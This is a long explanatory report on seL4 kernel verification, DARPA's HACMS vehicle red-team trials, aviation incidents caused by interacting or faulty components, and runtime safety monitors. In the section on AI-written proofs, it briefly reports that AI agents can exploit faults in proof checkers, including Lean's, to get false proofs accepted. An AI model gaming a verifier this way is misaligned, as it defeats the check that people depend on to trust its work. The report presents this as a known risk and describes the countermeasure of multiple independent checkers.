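| 10,000 lines | 12 × 1² | 12 |
| 20,000 lines | 12 × 2² | 48 |
| 100,000 lines as one piece | 12 × 10² | 1,200 |
| 100,000 lines as ten independent modules | 10 × 12 | 120 |

Under this rule, adding a second 10,000 lines to the core costs three times as much as the first. The break-even example for avionics assumed a fixed cost per line, which would make 100,000 lines only ten times as expensive as 10,000. The figure for ten modules is optimistic, because the team would also have to specify how the modules interact. Heiser points out that a minimal microkernel cannot easily gain from modules, since its functions depend heavily on each other.

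The same rule makes it misleading to compare projects by lines of proof per line of code. microkerneldude objects to a published table that gives 20 for seL4 and 5 to 15 for other verified systems. If effort grows with the square of size, a smaller system can have a lower ratio even when its developers use the same tools.

Changing the kernel takes more work when the change touches many invariants. A local optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new call that combined existing ones took about a week to verify. Adding interrupts and the memory tables took several months to design and write, and then 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

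Klein's example of a larger system that can benefit from the kernel's proof is a device that connects one terminal to either of two classified networks and must never let information pass between them. Each connection uses a copy of Linux with about a million lines of code. The only trusted program outside the kernel is a manager of about 2,000 lines. When the user switches networks, the manager deletes the running copy of Linux, clears the network cards and starts a new copy with access only to the other network. Because the kernel confines Linux to its capabilities, the team needs to verify only the manager, the initial distribution of capabilities and the argument that the design keeps the networks apart. Klein's team had a working version but had not yet completed those proofs.

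### What the proofs assume

The proofs still take several things for granted:

- The kernel's start-up code sets everything up correctly.
- The assembly code is correct.
- The kernel manages the cache and the processor's stored memory mappings correctly.
- The hardware works as its specification says.

In 2009 the team also had to assume that the compiler translated the C code correctly into machine instructions. A later project of about two person-years removed that assumption by comparing the binary with the C code.

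For hardware operations such as clearing the cache, the team used a very loose model and relied on ordinary testing. Faults in this area can therefore affect a kernel whose C code is proved correct. The seL4 (2026) release notes for version 16.0.0, published on 22 July, describe three security faults:

| Fault | Possible effect | Did it affect verified configurations? |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel could try to clean the cache for memory that was no longer mapped | The whole system crashes | Yes, on 32-bit Arm processors |
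| The kernel did not properly save one register when switching threads | One thread's value leaks into or overwrites another's | Yes, on Arm processors |
| A virtual machine and its manager could together make the kernel jump to an address they chose | Attackers run their own code with the kernel's privilege | No, only an unverified x86 configuration |

In the first two cases the fault was in an operation that the proof assumed to be correct. The notes list the crash as critical, and it affected every earlier version. An attacker could trigger it only from a program with enough capabilities, and some standard ways of building seL4 systems do not give their components enough.

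The project has since looked for more such faults. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that version 17.0.0 followed an audit of unverified configurations and of the code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic reported a number of the problems.

### Timing, budgets and multiple cores

Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, announced on 29 June that it had proved the C code of seL4's mixed-criticality configuration correct on RISC-V, an open processor design. This configuration enforces the time budgets from Heiser's example of a control loop and a network driver. Heiser had expected work on it to finish in 2027, and Proofcraft still has to extend the proof to 64-bit Arm.

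The proof work exposed several of the faults fixed in version 16.0.0, though the release notes do not identify which ones. The fixes to the mixed-criticality version include adding missing information to error messages and adding a missing check on a queue. In August, Proofcraft completed the proof of confidentiality for the standard version on 64-bit Arm.

Correct code can still leak information through timing. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, explains how:

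1. Program S fills the cache with its own data.
2. Program T runs and reads some memory, which pushes part of S's data out of the cache.
3. S reads its data again and times each read. The slow reads reveal which parts of memory T used.

Memory protection does not prevent timing leaks through the shared cache, because they occur without any program touching another's memory. The proposed defence, called time protection, gives each program its own part of the cache. At each switch between programs, the kernel also clears the state inside the core and waits until a fixed time has passed. Researchers have implemented this in seL4 on Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors, but the proof that it works is unfinished. Waiting for a fixed time should also help avionics kernels, where the time needed to clear the cache varies.

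The proofs do not yet cover seL4 running on more than one core. Proofcraft is extending them to a design in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. This design removes the need to prove that several cores can safely use the same kernel data at once, but it does not prevent interference between cores.

### How AI is changing the cost of proof

Two studies in 2026 tested AI on theorems from seL4. In February, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that a small language model that can run on a company's own computers proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06 percent, on a different set of 340 theorems. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in another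 seL4 benchmark. The system combines a language model that suggests the next step with conventional tools that repair faulty steps and discard dead ends.

He and colleagues also found that the system reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1 percent on average. If that held for all the refinement proofs, they would take about 3 person-years instead of 11. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the tests used theorems that people had already stated and supporting results they had already proved. On a new kernel, engineers would also have to find the right invariants.

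Later systems did much better on other software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, July 2026) reported that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, a logic for verifying programs, without human help. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) described a new checker for proofs in the Lean language, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision from an expert.

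The largest example is *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026). AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging service, down to its machine code. They wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, compared with 200,000 for seL4 in 2009. A person guides the agent that writes the specifications, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it.

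People need to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, though they do not need to read the 6.5 million lines. Those 26,000 lines are about three times the length of seL4's C code in 2009. A mistake in them could make a valid proof worthless, just as a wrong assumption about the cache left verified versions of seL4 open to a crash.

The checker must also be sound, since an AI agent can exploit a fault in it to get a false proof accepted. De Moura reports that agents are very effective at finding such faults, including in Lean's official checker. Because of this, Lean now includes four more checkers, so users can check a proof with several independently built programs.

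If proof effort still grows with the square of specification size, a small core will keep its advantage even when proofs become cheaper. With a tenfold fall in cost, the same budget would cover a specification only about three times as large, because the square root of ten is about 3.2. Whether AI-written proofs follow the same rule is unknown.

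## Did a small verified core protect real vehicles from attack?

The proof of seL4 covers only the kernel, so it does not show whether a vehicle that also runs a lot of ordinary software can resist an attack. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested this between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers rebuilt much of the software on several vehicles, and a red team of professional hackers tried to break in.

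Rockwell Collins led the air team, which included Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the seL4 group. Researchers developed their methods on a small commercial quadcopter, whose software every researcher on the programme could read and change. Boeing's engineers then applied the methods to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. A separate ground team did similar work on a robot and a heavy army truck.

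### The takeover at the start

The red team came from Draper, a research firm, and AIS, which tests computer systems for security weaknesses, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA program makes progress with aircraft cyber security research* (2016). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, reports that the attackers had all the source code and design documents but no physical access to the vehicles. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker could launch them against many vehicles at once.

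The red team first had six weeks with the original vehicles. It took control of the quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* reports that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour, through weaknesses involving third-party components. The team then reached the helicopter's flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

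The researchers then worked in three 18-month phases, and the red team attacked the rebuilt vehicles after each one. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team's members also attended design meetings, so the defence did not depend on secrecy.

### How the architecture confined an attacker

Each aircraft had two computers by the second phase. The flight computer read the sensors and kept the aircraft stable. The mission computer communicated with the ground station, managed the route and ran the camera. The team put seL4 on the mission computer because outside attacks would reach that computer first.

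The engineers began with a formal model that listed the software components and every permitted connection between them. They used automated tools to check properties of this model, such as that the helicopter obeys only ground stations with the necessary authority. They rewrote critical components in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors by forbidding the operations that cause them. Another tool then used the model to generate the system's configuration and the code that connects the components.

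Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe the result on the quadcopter. The camera software, the WiFi link and a copy of Linux shared one unverified partition. A separate cryptography component checked all commands, and only this component could send messages towards the flight computer. Suppose an attacker has taken over Linux and wants to steer the aircraft:

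- A message sent straight to the flight computer fails because Linux has no capability for that link.
- An attempt to read the cryptographic keys fails because they are in another component's memory.
- A forged command sent through the permitted channel reaches the cryptography component, which discards it because it lacks valid authentication.

The third defence needs a correct cryptography component as well as a correct kernel, so both belong to the certified core. The configuration does too, as on a partitioned aircraft computer. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so the seL4 group's tools also produced proofs that the generated permissions matched the component diagram. In 2018 the proof about system start-up still covered only a precise model of the start-up program, not its code, and the argument from the diagram to the security of the whole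 aircraft was still informal.

The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the flight computer communicated with the outside world only through the mission computer.

### How much of the code the team verified

According to DARPA, the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines. That count must leave out Linux, which is far larger. Even so, because the team rewrote 80 percent of the counted code, the quadcopter is weak evidence that a small core is enough.

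Rewriting a program in Ivory also gives a much weaker guarantee than the seL4 proof. It rules out memory errors, but the program can still calculate the wrong answer. The team proved full correctness only for selected parts, such as seL4 and a geofence, which overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a defined area.

The helicopter is a better test because more of its old software remained. Its mission computer began with 87,000 lines of C++ and its flight computer with 20,000 lines of C. The team rewrote part of the mission software, then the flight computer's input and output and the outer control loops. Cofer and colleagues write that the new technology made up most of the helicopter's software by the end, but they give no line count.

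Fisher and colleagues concluded that developers should not try to verify all their code, which was far beyond the methods of 2017. Those methods have since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### Attacks from inside the aircraft

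After the first phase, the red team spent six weeks trying to disrupt the quadcopter by radio and failed. In a harder test during the second phase, the team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. Over another six weeks, it could not get out of that partition or disturb the rest of the vehicle. When it attacked from inside the partition during flight, it destroyed the camera application, but every function needed for flight kept working.

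In the final helicopter flight, in February 2017, the attackers used hostile camera software and a compromised device plugged in during maintenance. They took over some subsystems but could not affect the safety of the flight. The pilots noticed no difference between the new software and the old.

DARPA writes that the programme was willing to risk the lives of the two test pilots aboard. Klein and colleagues (2018) mention only one safety pilot, who did not touch the controls. DARPA's description exaggerates how much the crew depended on the verified software, because the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and fly by hand.

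Cofer and colleagues write that the red team called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" in its final report. The red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the verified components it assessed.

### The retrofit in four stages

The researchers compared their method to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Klein and colleagues' 2018 paper explains it with a simplified version of the helicopter's mission computer:

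1. Engineers run the entire old system, unchanged, in one virtual machine on seL4. This adds no security, because all the software is still in one partition.
2. They split the system into several partitions with narrow channels between them. In the example, the ground-station link and the camera software each get their own copy of Linux, and a small separate component manages the shared network.
3. They rewrite the most critical partitions to run directly on the kernel, without Linux. Here these are the ground link, the cryptography and the mission manager. The camera stays in Linux.
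4. They assess the whole system from the assurance of each component and the isolation between them.

The network component shows how the last stage can save work. It is ordinary C code, and an attacker who took it over could alter or insert messages. But the messages are encrypted, and the cryptography component rejects any that fail its checks. The network component therefore needs less assurance than the cryptography, even though every command passes through it.

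Finer partitions give stronger isolation, but they require more redesign and more time for messages between components. The team kept the camera in Linux because the extra protection would not have justified rewriting it.

Boeing engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, with some support from the researchers. The engineers came from Boeing's defence business as well as its research division, which suggests that engineers who do not specialise in proofs can use the method.

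The cost is less clear. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* describes the air team's work as an $18 million project lasting four and a half years. That sum covers five organisations, new tools and both aircraft, so it does not show what a single retrofit cost. The 2018 paper claims that developers can build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing, but it gives no cost comparison for the helicopter.

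### What the tests did not cover

As Anderson warned, a failed attack proves little, and the red team may have missed a flaw. The quadcopter's mission computer had a 32-bit Arm processor, so its kernel probably contained the cache fault that the seL4 project disclosed in July 2026. The Linux partition may not have had the capabilities needed to trigger it. The proofs make the HACMS result much stronger than a failed attack alone, but they did not cover the part of the kernel where this fault occurs.

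The programme also excluded some threats. It assumed that the hardware worked correctly. It excluded radio jamming because no software can guarantee that a blocked message arrives. The team treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, because it did not want to limit what a military operator may do. An attacker who took over an authorised user's identity could therefore command the vehicle.

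Isolation also does not protect functions inside a partition that an attacker has taken over. On the quadcopter, an attacker could still disable the camera. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, reports that in the helicopter's original design, an attack on the data-logging software could spread to the camera and force the crew to abandon the mission. The retrofit put logging and the camera in separate partitions, so the same attack stopped at the logging software.

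A compromised partition can also send false data through a permitted channel. The helicopter can circle a point on the ground chosen with its camera, so a false position could send it to the wrong place. The mission manager checks the camera's data, but a check that rejects impossible positions may still accept a plausible wrong one. The geofence limits the harm by keeping the aircraft inside its permitted area.

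In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied harmful commands that are correctly formed and come from an authorised ground station. One such command opens a drone's parachute while it is climbing. Another attack uses a series of changes to the control settings, each within its allowed range, that together make the drone unstable. The isolation used in HACMS lets these commands through because they arrive by the proper channel.

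The team added a monitor that compares each command with rules about the drone's state and settings. It used seL4 to separate the monitor and the autopilot from the network software, so that an attacker in the network software could not bypass the checks. In simulation, the team measured how long messages took and how much memory the system used with two common autopilot programs:

| Configuration | ArduPilot: delay | ArduPilot: memory | PX4: delay | PX4: memory |
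|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms | 39 MB | 1.0 ms | 90 MB |
| With isolation | 3.8 ms | 71 MB | 6.7 ms | 121 MB |
| With isolation and monitor | 4.1 ms | 85 MB | 6.9 ms | 135 MB |

Isolation accounts for most of the added delay and memory. The monitor adds about 0.25 ms and 14 MB in both cases. Amorim and colleagues attribute much of the delay to how their partitions exchange data, which they expect to improve.

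The monitor caught all three types of attack that the team tried. However, the team wrote the monitor's rules with those attacks in mind, so the result does not show how many others it would catch. A strict rule can also block a useful command. For example, a skilled operator might open the parachute early to avoid a collision.

### From HACMS to CASE and PROVERS

HACMS relied on specialists in formal methods, and Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 in the world. DARPA's next programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), aimed to make the approach repeatable by building more of the expertise into tools. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes how engineers start from a model of their system, and the tools suggest security requirements and add protective components such as filters and monitors. The tools can generate some of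 these components from a specification, together with a proof that the code matches it.

In the final demonstration, in December 2021, the team added wireless tablets to an existing Collins Aerospace system for military helicopters. A gateway running seL4 sat between the tablets and the rest of the avionics. It checked the software on each tablet before trusting it and filtered the messages between them. It also monitored position reports from other aircraft and marked suspected fakes, which isolation alone cannot do. The team had prepared the attacks used in the demonstration, so this was a weaker test than giving a red team six weeks to find its own.

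Albon (2025), in *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, reports that some of DARPA's tools had reached military programmes but were in limited use. The agency's PROVERS programme, which began work with the seL4 group in March 2024, therefore aims at ordinary software engineers and the tools they already use.

*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, September 2025) reports that Collins ran its RapidEdge drone software, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission by several drones, with part of it running on a real processor board. Cofer lists better security among the benefits, since the virtual machine had only one connection to the outside. But this was mainly the first stage of the HACMS retrofit, and an attacker who got in through that connection would still have controlled the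 whole RapidEdge partition. The planned next steps include a firewall and a monitor of the software's behaviour.

RapidEdge also needs several processor cores, and seL4's support for them was unfinished. The team ran one part on seL4 and simulated two others elsewhere.

Proofcraft, which is also working on seL4 under PROVERS, has made it easier to host Linux under the kernel's confidentiality proof. The proof used to require one fixed timetable for as long as the system ran. A Linux partition that needed long time slots to start up had to keep them afterwards, which made other programs wait longer. Since version 15.0.0, in 2026, engineers have been able to load one timetable for start-up and another for normal operation.

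The last phase of PROVERS runs from September 2026 to September 2027. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, the group plans to finish verifying the critical components of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, and to make it usable by engineers with no background in formal methods.

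## Why can isolated components still cause an accident together?

The hackers who attacked DARPA's helicopter could not escape their partition, but false data from a compromised camera could still have sent the aircraft to the wrong place. Rushby explains in *Modular Certification* that, with partitioning, a faulty component can harm a sound one only by supplying wrong data or doing its own job wrongly. Even if no partition contains a faulty program, components that all work as designed can be unsafe in combination, and the platform they share can fail, affecting all of them at once.

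### False data over a permitted channel

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the nose-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt into the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

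The A330 has three air data units, which measure quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). A wing stalls if this angle is too high, so the flight-control computers push the nose down when they detect a high value. Two minutes before the first pitch-down, unit 1 began sending short bursts of wrong values marked as valid. Its processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another.

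The air data units and the flight-control computers were separate boxes, and the false values travelled over the intended connection between them. Even Rushby's Gold Standard, in which every partition has its own computer and dedicated lines, would not have stopped them.

The flight-control computers did check their inputs. They normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. If either differed sharply from the other readings, they kept using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This check failed in one specific sequence:

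1. Unit 1 sends a false high angle. The computers reject it and hold the earlier value.
2. The false reading ends in less than a second.
3. After 1.2 seconds, the computers return to normal operation and accept the next values from units 1 and 2 as valid.
4. At that moment unit 1 sends another false reading, 50.6 degrees. The average with unit 2's normal reading is 26 degrees, so the computers command the nose down.

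For most other measurements, the computers used the median of the three values. One wrong value cannot push the median outside the range of the two good ones. If the good readings are 1 and 2 degrees, the median of 1, 2 and 50.6 is 2. For the angle of attack, Airbus instead averaged two readings because of aerodynamic effects at the sensors' locations.

Airbus introduced the flaw when it redesigned this algorithm in 1991 and 1992, after flight tests exposed a problem with the first version. The safety assessment identified the danger that a false high angle could cause a pitch-down, but not this sequence. The supplier's analysis of how the unit could fail did not include repeated false readings, which the ATSB says have occurred only three times in over 128 million hours of operation.

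The aircraft also met its numerical safety target. ATSB classed the event as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, and the guidance for hazardous events allowed a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. One such event in 28 million flight hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single event, but it shows that a design can meet the target and still contain a flaw that injures more than a hundred people.

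### Correct components that disturb each other

The autopilot and autothrottle, which tend to disturb each other when nothing coordinates them, illustrate the second route. Suppose a gust makes the aircraft sink:

1. The autopilot raises the nose to regain height.
2. Climbing costs speed, so the autothrottle adds thrust.
3. The extra thrust makes the aircraft climb faster than the autopilot intended, so the autopilot lowers the nose.
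4. The speed rises, and the autothrottle reduces thrust.

Each system does its own job, but together they can keep disturbing the aircraft. Rushby attributes the division between them to "largely accidental historical factors".

Rushby quotes the control engineer Lambregts, who reported that turbulence or changing winds could excite the problem until the ride became unacceptable. Pilots of older Boeing 747s dealt with it by switching the autopilot to a mode that only held altitude. The changes made on later aircraft, including a much slower autothrottle response, took "very difficult and costly development". Boeing also introduced a new altitude-change mode on the 757 and 767. Its logic relied on assumptions that held only in certain operations, and Lambregts reported several incidents in which it did not carry out the pilot's command properly.

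This evidence is mostly about ride quality and poor control, and the link to fatal crashes, through pilots' confusion over modes, is indirect.

Better isolation would not have helped, since the two functions already had separate computers. Rushby sees shared computers as a chance to divide the work differently, such as by having one function control both thrust and pitch. But the elevation rule could make a combined controller more expensive to assure, unless engineers could partition it internally. The division of software that is cheapest to assure may therefore not be the safest one for controlling the aircraft.

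### A platform that fails under every partition

In March 2020, the FAA ordered airlines to repeatedly turn the electrical power of their Boeing 787s off and on. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains that after 51 days of continuous power, the Common Core System may stop checking the age of messages on its network. If a network switch also fails, old data can reach the cockpit displays as if it were current.

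The FAA lists several possible results, some potentially catastrophic. Both pilots might see a misleading altitude or attitude (the aircraft's angle to the horizon). Both might see a misleading airspeed with no failure message and no stall or overspeed warning. The indications for both engines might be wrong. Pilots can often detect a bad instrument by comparing the two sides of the cockpit, but that does not work if both sides show the same outdated value.

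Partitioning can hold throughout such a failure. The display program keeps its memory and processor time, and correctly displays the data it receives. The FAA's order cites a report of the fault, not an accident. Each power cycle takes an hour of labour, which the agency priced at $85, or $16,660 for the 196 aircraft on the US register. The FAA judged the risk serious enough to issue the order without first inviting public comment.

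EASA, the European regulator, had already ordered something similar for the Airbus A350. Its *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129* (2017) required airlines to reset the aircraft's power at least every 149 hours, just over six days. The order followed events in service in which some systems lost contact with the network. The effects ranged from loss of a backup to complete loss of a function hosted on the shared equipment.

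EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0209R1* (2019) applies the same limit to the A380, where several shared modules could lose the ability to send messages. Airbus has since written new software for both types. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1*, which took effect in July 2019, exempts airlines from the resets on A350s that have the new software.

Extra copies of a module offer little protection against this kind of fault, because identical modules that start together reach the limit together. Two other 787 faults, both outside the Common Core System, show the same pattern. FAA (2020) describes a report that all three flight control modules might reset at once after 22 days of continuous power. FAA (2018) warns that the generator control units could all shut down after 248 days, which would cut off all the aircraft's alternating-current power. The 248-day figure may come from a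 signed 32-bit counter, which would pass its maximum of 2,147,483,647 after 248.6 days if it increased by one every hundredth of a second. The FAA later required new software for both the flight controls and the generators.

Airbus had prepared for the loss of the A380's platform by requiring that the consequences be no worse than hazardous. A platform that keeps running but delivers old data is a different problem, because the crew may see no sign that anything has failed.

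### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that engineers cannot find such hazards by making each component reliable. In *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), she calls safety "a system property, not a component property". Traditional methods treat accidents as chains of failures, but software does not wear out or break. It does what its developers intended, which may be unsafe in the surrounding system. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she traces most software-related losses to wrong or incomplete requirements.

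One of her examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Unexpected reactions produced gas in a reactor. An automatic device closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded even though no safety device had failed.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, chooses its commands using a model of the process it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. An accident can happen when the model is wrong, when the controller makes a bad decision, or when two controllers work against each other. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

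1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, including software, operators and, where relevant, managers and regulators.
3. Find the circumstances in which each command, or the lack of one, would be unsafe.
4. Work out how those circumstances could arise.

Steps 3 and 4 might give these results for the three aviation cases:

| Case | Unsafe command | How it could arise |
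|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | The flight-control computers push the nose down at a normal angle of attack | They accept a false reading as valid |
| Autopilot and autothrottle | One system makes a correction that disturbs the other's | Neither coordinates with the other |
| Boeing 787 | The pilots adjust speed or height when they should not | The displays show old data without a warning |

An assessor who checked only whether each program met its specification could miss all three. The A330's algorithm, for example, worked as Airbus had designed it.

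STPA might not have prevented the Qantas accident, however. In its assessment, Airbus had already identified the unsafe command in the table but missed the sequence of two false readings 1.2 seconds apart. Analysts using STPA would still have had to find that sequence themselves in step 4.

Leveson's best evidence for STPA comes from a fertiliser plant. Before part of the plant opened, a team of experts analysed it using HAZOP, a standard method in which engineers ask what would happen if each flow, pressure or other condition departed from its intended value. They recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement to shut off a gas supply valve, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second expert team, with less than half the people and less than half the time, later applied STPA to the same design without knowing about the fire and found the problem.

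This is a single comparison, and John Thomas, who co-wrote it, also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. Leveson says that few scientific comparisons exist and that more are needed. The study also did not test STPA against the methods used for aircraft.

Partitioning does little to reduce the cost of this kind of analysis. That cost is part of *I*, the cost of integration in the break-even condition for certification cost, and depends more on how the functions interact than on how many lines of code they have.

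### Contracts that cover failure

Rushby looked for a way to do part of this work one component at a time. He concedes that this is impossible in general, citing Concorde's tyres. A tyre normally affects the aircraft through mechanical forces and heat, but a tyre that disintegrates can also puncture a fuel tank in the wing. Engineers can discover that hazard only by studying the tyre on that particular aircraft.

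Software on a partitioned computer is easier to analyse because partitioning stops components from affecting each other through undeclared routes. Rushby adapts a technique called assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers certify component A on stated assumptions about component B, certify B on stated assumptions about A, and then check that each component's guarantees satisfy the other's assumptions. These assumptions and guarantees usually describe normal operation, but for certification Rushby adds what each component still guarantees when something has failed.

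One of his examples is a thrust reverser, which directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. The reverser's software uses data from the engine controller. Its contract with the controller might look like this, with invented details:

| Level | Engine controller guarantees | Thrust reverser guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | The engine is under control and its data is correct | It opens on command after landing |
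| 1 | The engine is under control, but its data may be missing or wrong | It stays closed |
| 2 | The software has failed, and a mechanical backup shuts the engine down | It stays closed |

The reverser can keep its level 1 guarantee only if it checks that incoming data is intact and recent. Rushby also requires that failures do not grow as they spread. If a component's own faults are no worse than level *i*, and all its neighbours deliver their guarantees at level *i* or better, the component must also deliver level *i* or better. Otherwise, missing data might keep the reverser closed, which might then make the engine controller drop to a lower level.

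Rushby recommends that a program clear each value after reading it, so that it can tell next time whether the sender has supplied a new one. This detects a sender that has stopped, but not a network that delivers old messages as new. To detect those, the receiver needs a time stamp and a clock it can trust. Programs should also never have to wait for each other to make progress. If a sender waits for an acknowledgement from a program that has failed, the sender stops too, just as the flight controls could stall while waiting for space in the maintenance log's queue.

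Bate and Conmy, in *Safe Composition of Real Time Software*, applied contracts to the boundary between an operating system and its applications. They studied L4, a small kernel with seven calls. For each function, they asked what would happen if the kernel omitted an action, did something unrequested, acted early or late, or produced a wrong value. They report that a component of this size typically yields 20 to 30 requirements. The application must meet some of these, such as choosing correct priorities, and the kernel or the hardware must meet others.

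Their results also show why contracts need context. One requirement was to disable interrupts and another was to enforce them. The right choice depends on whether a late response would be dangerous in the particular system.

A few days into its mission, NASA's Mars Pathfinder kept resetting itself. Medium-priority tasks repeatedly interrupted a low-priority task while it was using a resource that a high-priority task needed. Another task detected that the high-priority task had not finished and reset the system. According to Bate and Conmy, the operating system was performing as intended, but a default setting was wrong for this mission.

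### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Contracts work best when components have few connections, a connected component's failure shows up as missing, late or wrong data, and the receiver has a safe response. The thrust reverser can stay closed, but the flight-control computers on Qantas 72 had no comparable safe response because they needed a value for the angle of attack throughout the flight.

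Airbus told the ATSB it had assumed its algorithm could handle any problem in a single air data unit. The investigators found no sign that anyone had formally recorded this assumption. They also doubted that recording it would have led to more tests, because the developers had already considered the kinds of wrong output they knew about.

A stricter contract would assume nothing about the faulty unit, which Rushby says some fault-tolerant designs can support. Engineers would then have to show that the computers respond safely to every possible sequence of values from that unit. The median passes this test because it stays between the two good readings whatever the third is. A proof for the algorithm that Airbus used would have failed at the end of the 1.2 seconds, when the computers accepted the next values as valid. The stricter contract would have exposed this flaw, but Airbus would still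 have had to solve the problem with the sensors' positions.

A contract between the autopilot and the autothrottle would expose a different problem, a conflict between their assumptions. If the autopilot's guarantee assumes steady thrust and the autothrottle's guarantee assumes steady pitch, neither assumption holds when both systems are working. Engineers could find this conflict before the aircraft flew, but would have to redesign the controls to remove it.

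The power-cycling orders concern every program's assumption that the platform works no matter how long it has been running. EASA's order in effect added a missing condition to the A350's contract. The shared modules guarantee communication only if the airline resets them at least every 149 hours. Such a condition belongs in the platform's usage domain, but this one became known only after airlines reported failures.

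Testing cannot cover every pattern of inputs to a complex system. The ATSB therefore recommends that, where practicable, engineers examine safety-critical functions with different input values in each mode of operation, and especially during changes between modes. It accepts that this would be difficult for a whole system, but considers it more justifiable for a safety-critical function or a change to a small part of a system.

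## Can a small trusted monitor make a learned controller safe?

The stricter contract for Qantas 72, in which the flight-control computers assume nothing about a faulty air data unit, also suits a component that nobody can check completely, such as a learned controller. Developers train a learned controller on examples or by trial and error instead of writing its rules. The controller is usually a neural network, which uses a large set of numbers to turn sensor readings into commands.

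Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the usual evidence works badly for learned controllers. A developer cannot trace each part of a network to a written requirement, because the behaviour comes from the training data. Test coverage is also almost uninformative, since a single test can exercise the whole network. Engineers can instead assure a small monitor that overrules the controller before it does harm.

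### Accepted ways to lower a level

Aircraft makers assign levels to functions under ARP4754, a guideline from the standards body SAE International. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent functions both fail, the maker may develop one to Level A and the other to Level B or C, or develop both to Level B. Each must still meet the level that its own failure would warrant. The two must also have independent requirements, so that one misunderstanding cannot make both fail.

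ISO 26262 has a similar rule for cars, called ASIL decomposition. Engineers can split a requirement at ASIL D, the strictest level, between two independent parts:

| One part | Other part |
|---|---|
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |
| ASIL D | Ordinary quality management, with no safety level |

The last split suits a complex controller supervised by a monitor, because it assigns the whole safety requirement to the monitor. Engineers must still integrate and test the two together to ASIL D.

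Aviation's rule saves less when the joint failure would be catastrophic, because the lesser function must then meet at least Level C. Level C keeps most of Level A's objectives, including checks on detailed requirements and source code that are poorly suited to neural networks. ARP4754 allows the lesser function the much cheaper Level D only when the joint failure is hazardous or less severe.

### The Simplex design

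Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, the best-known design for such a monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its four parts:

- a controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network
- a monitor that watches for an imminent breach of a safety limit
- a simple backup controller that engineers have verified
- a verified switch that gives control to one or the other.

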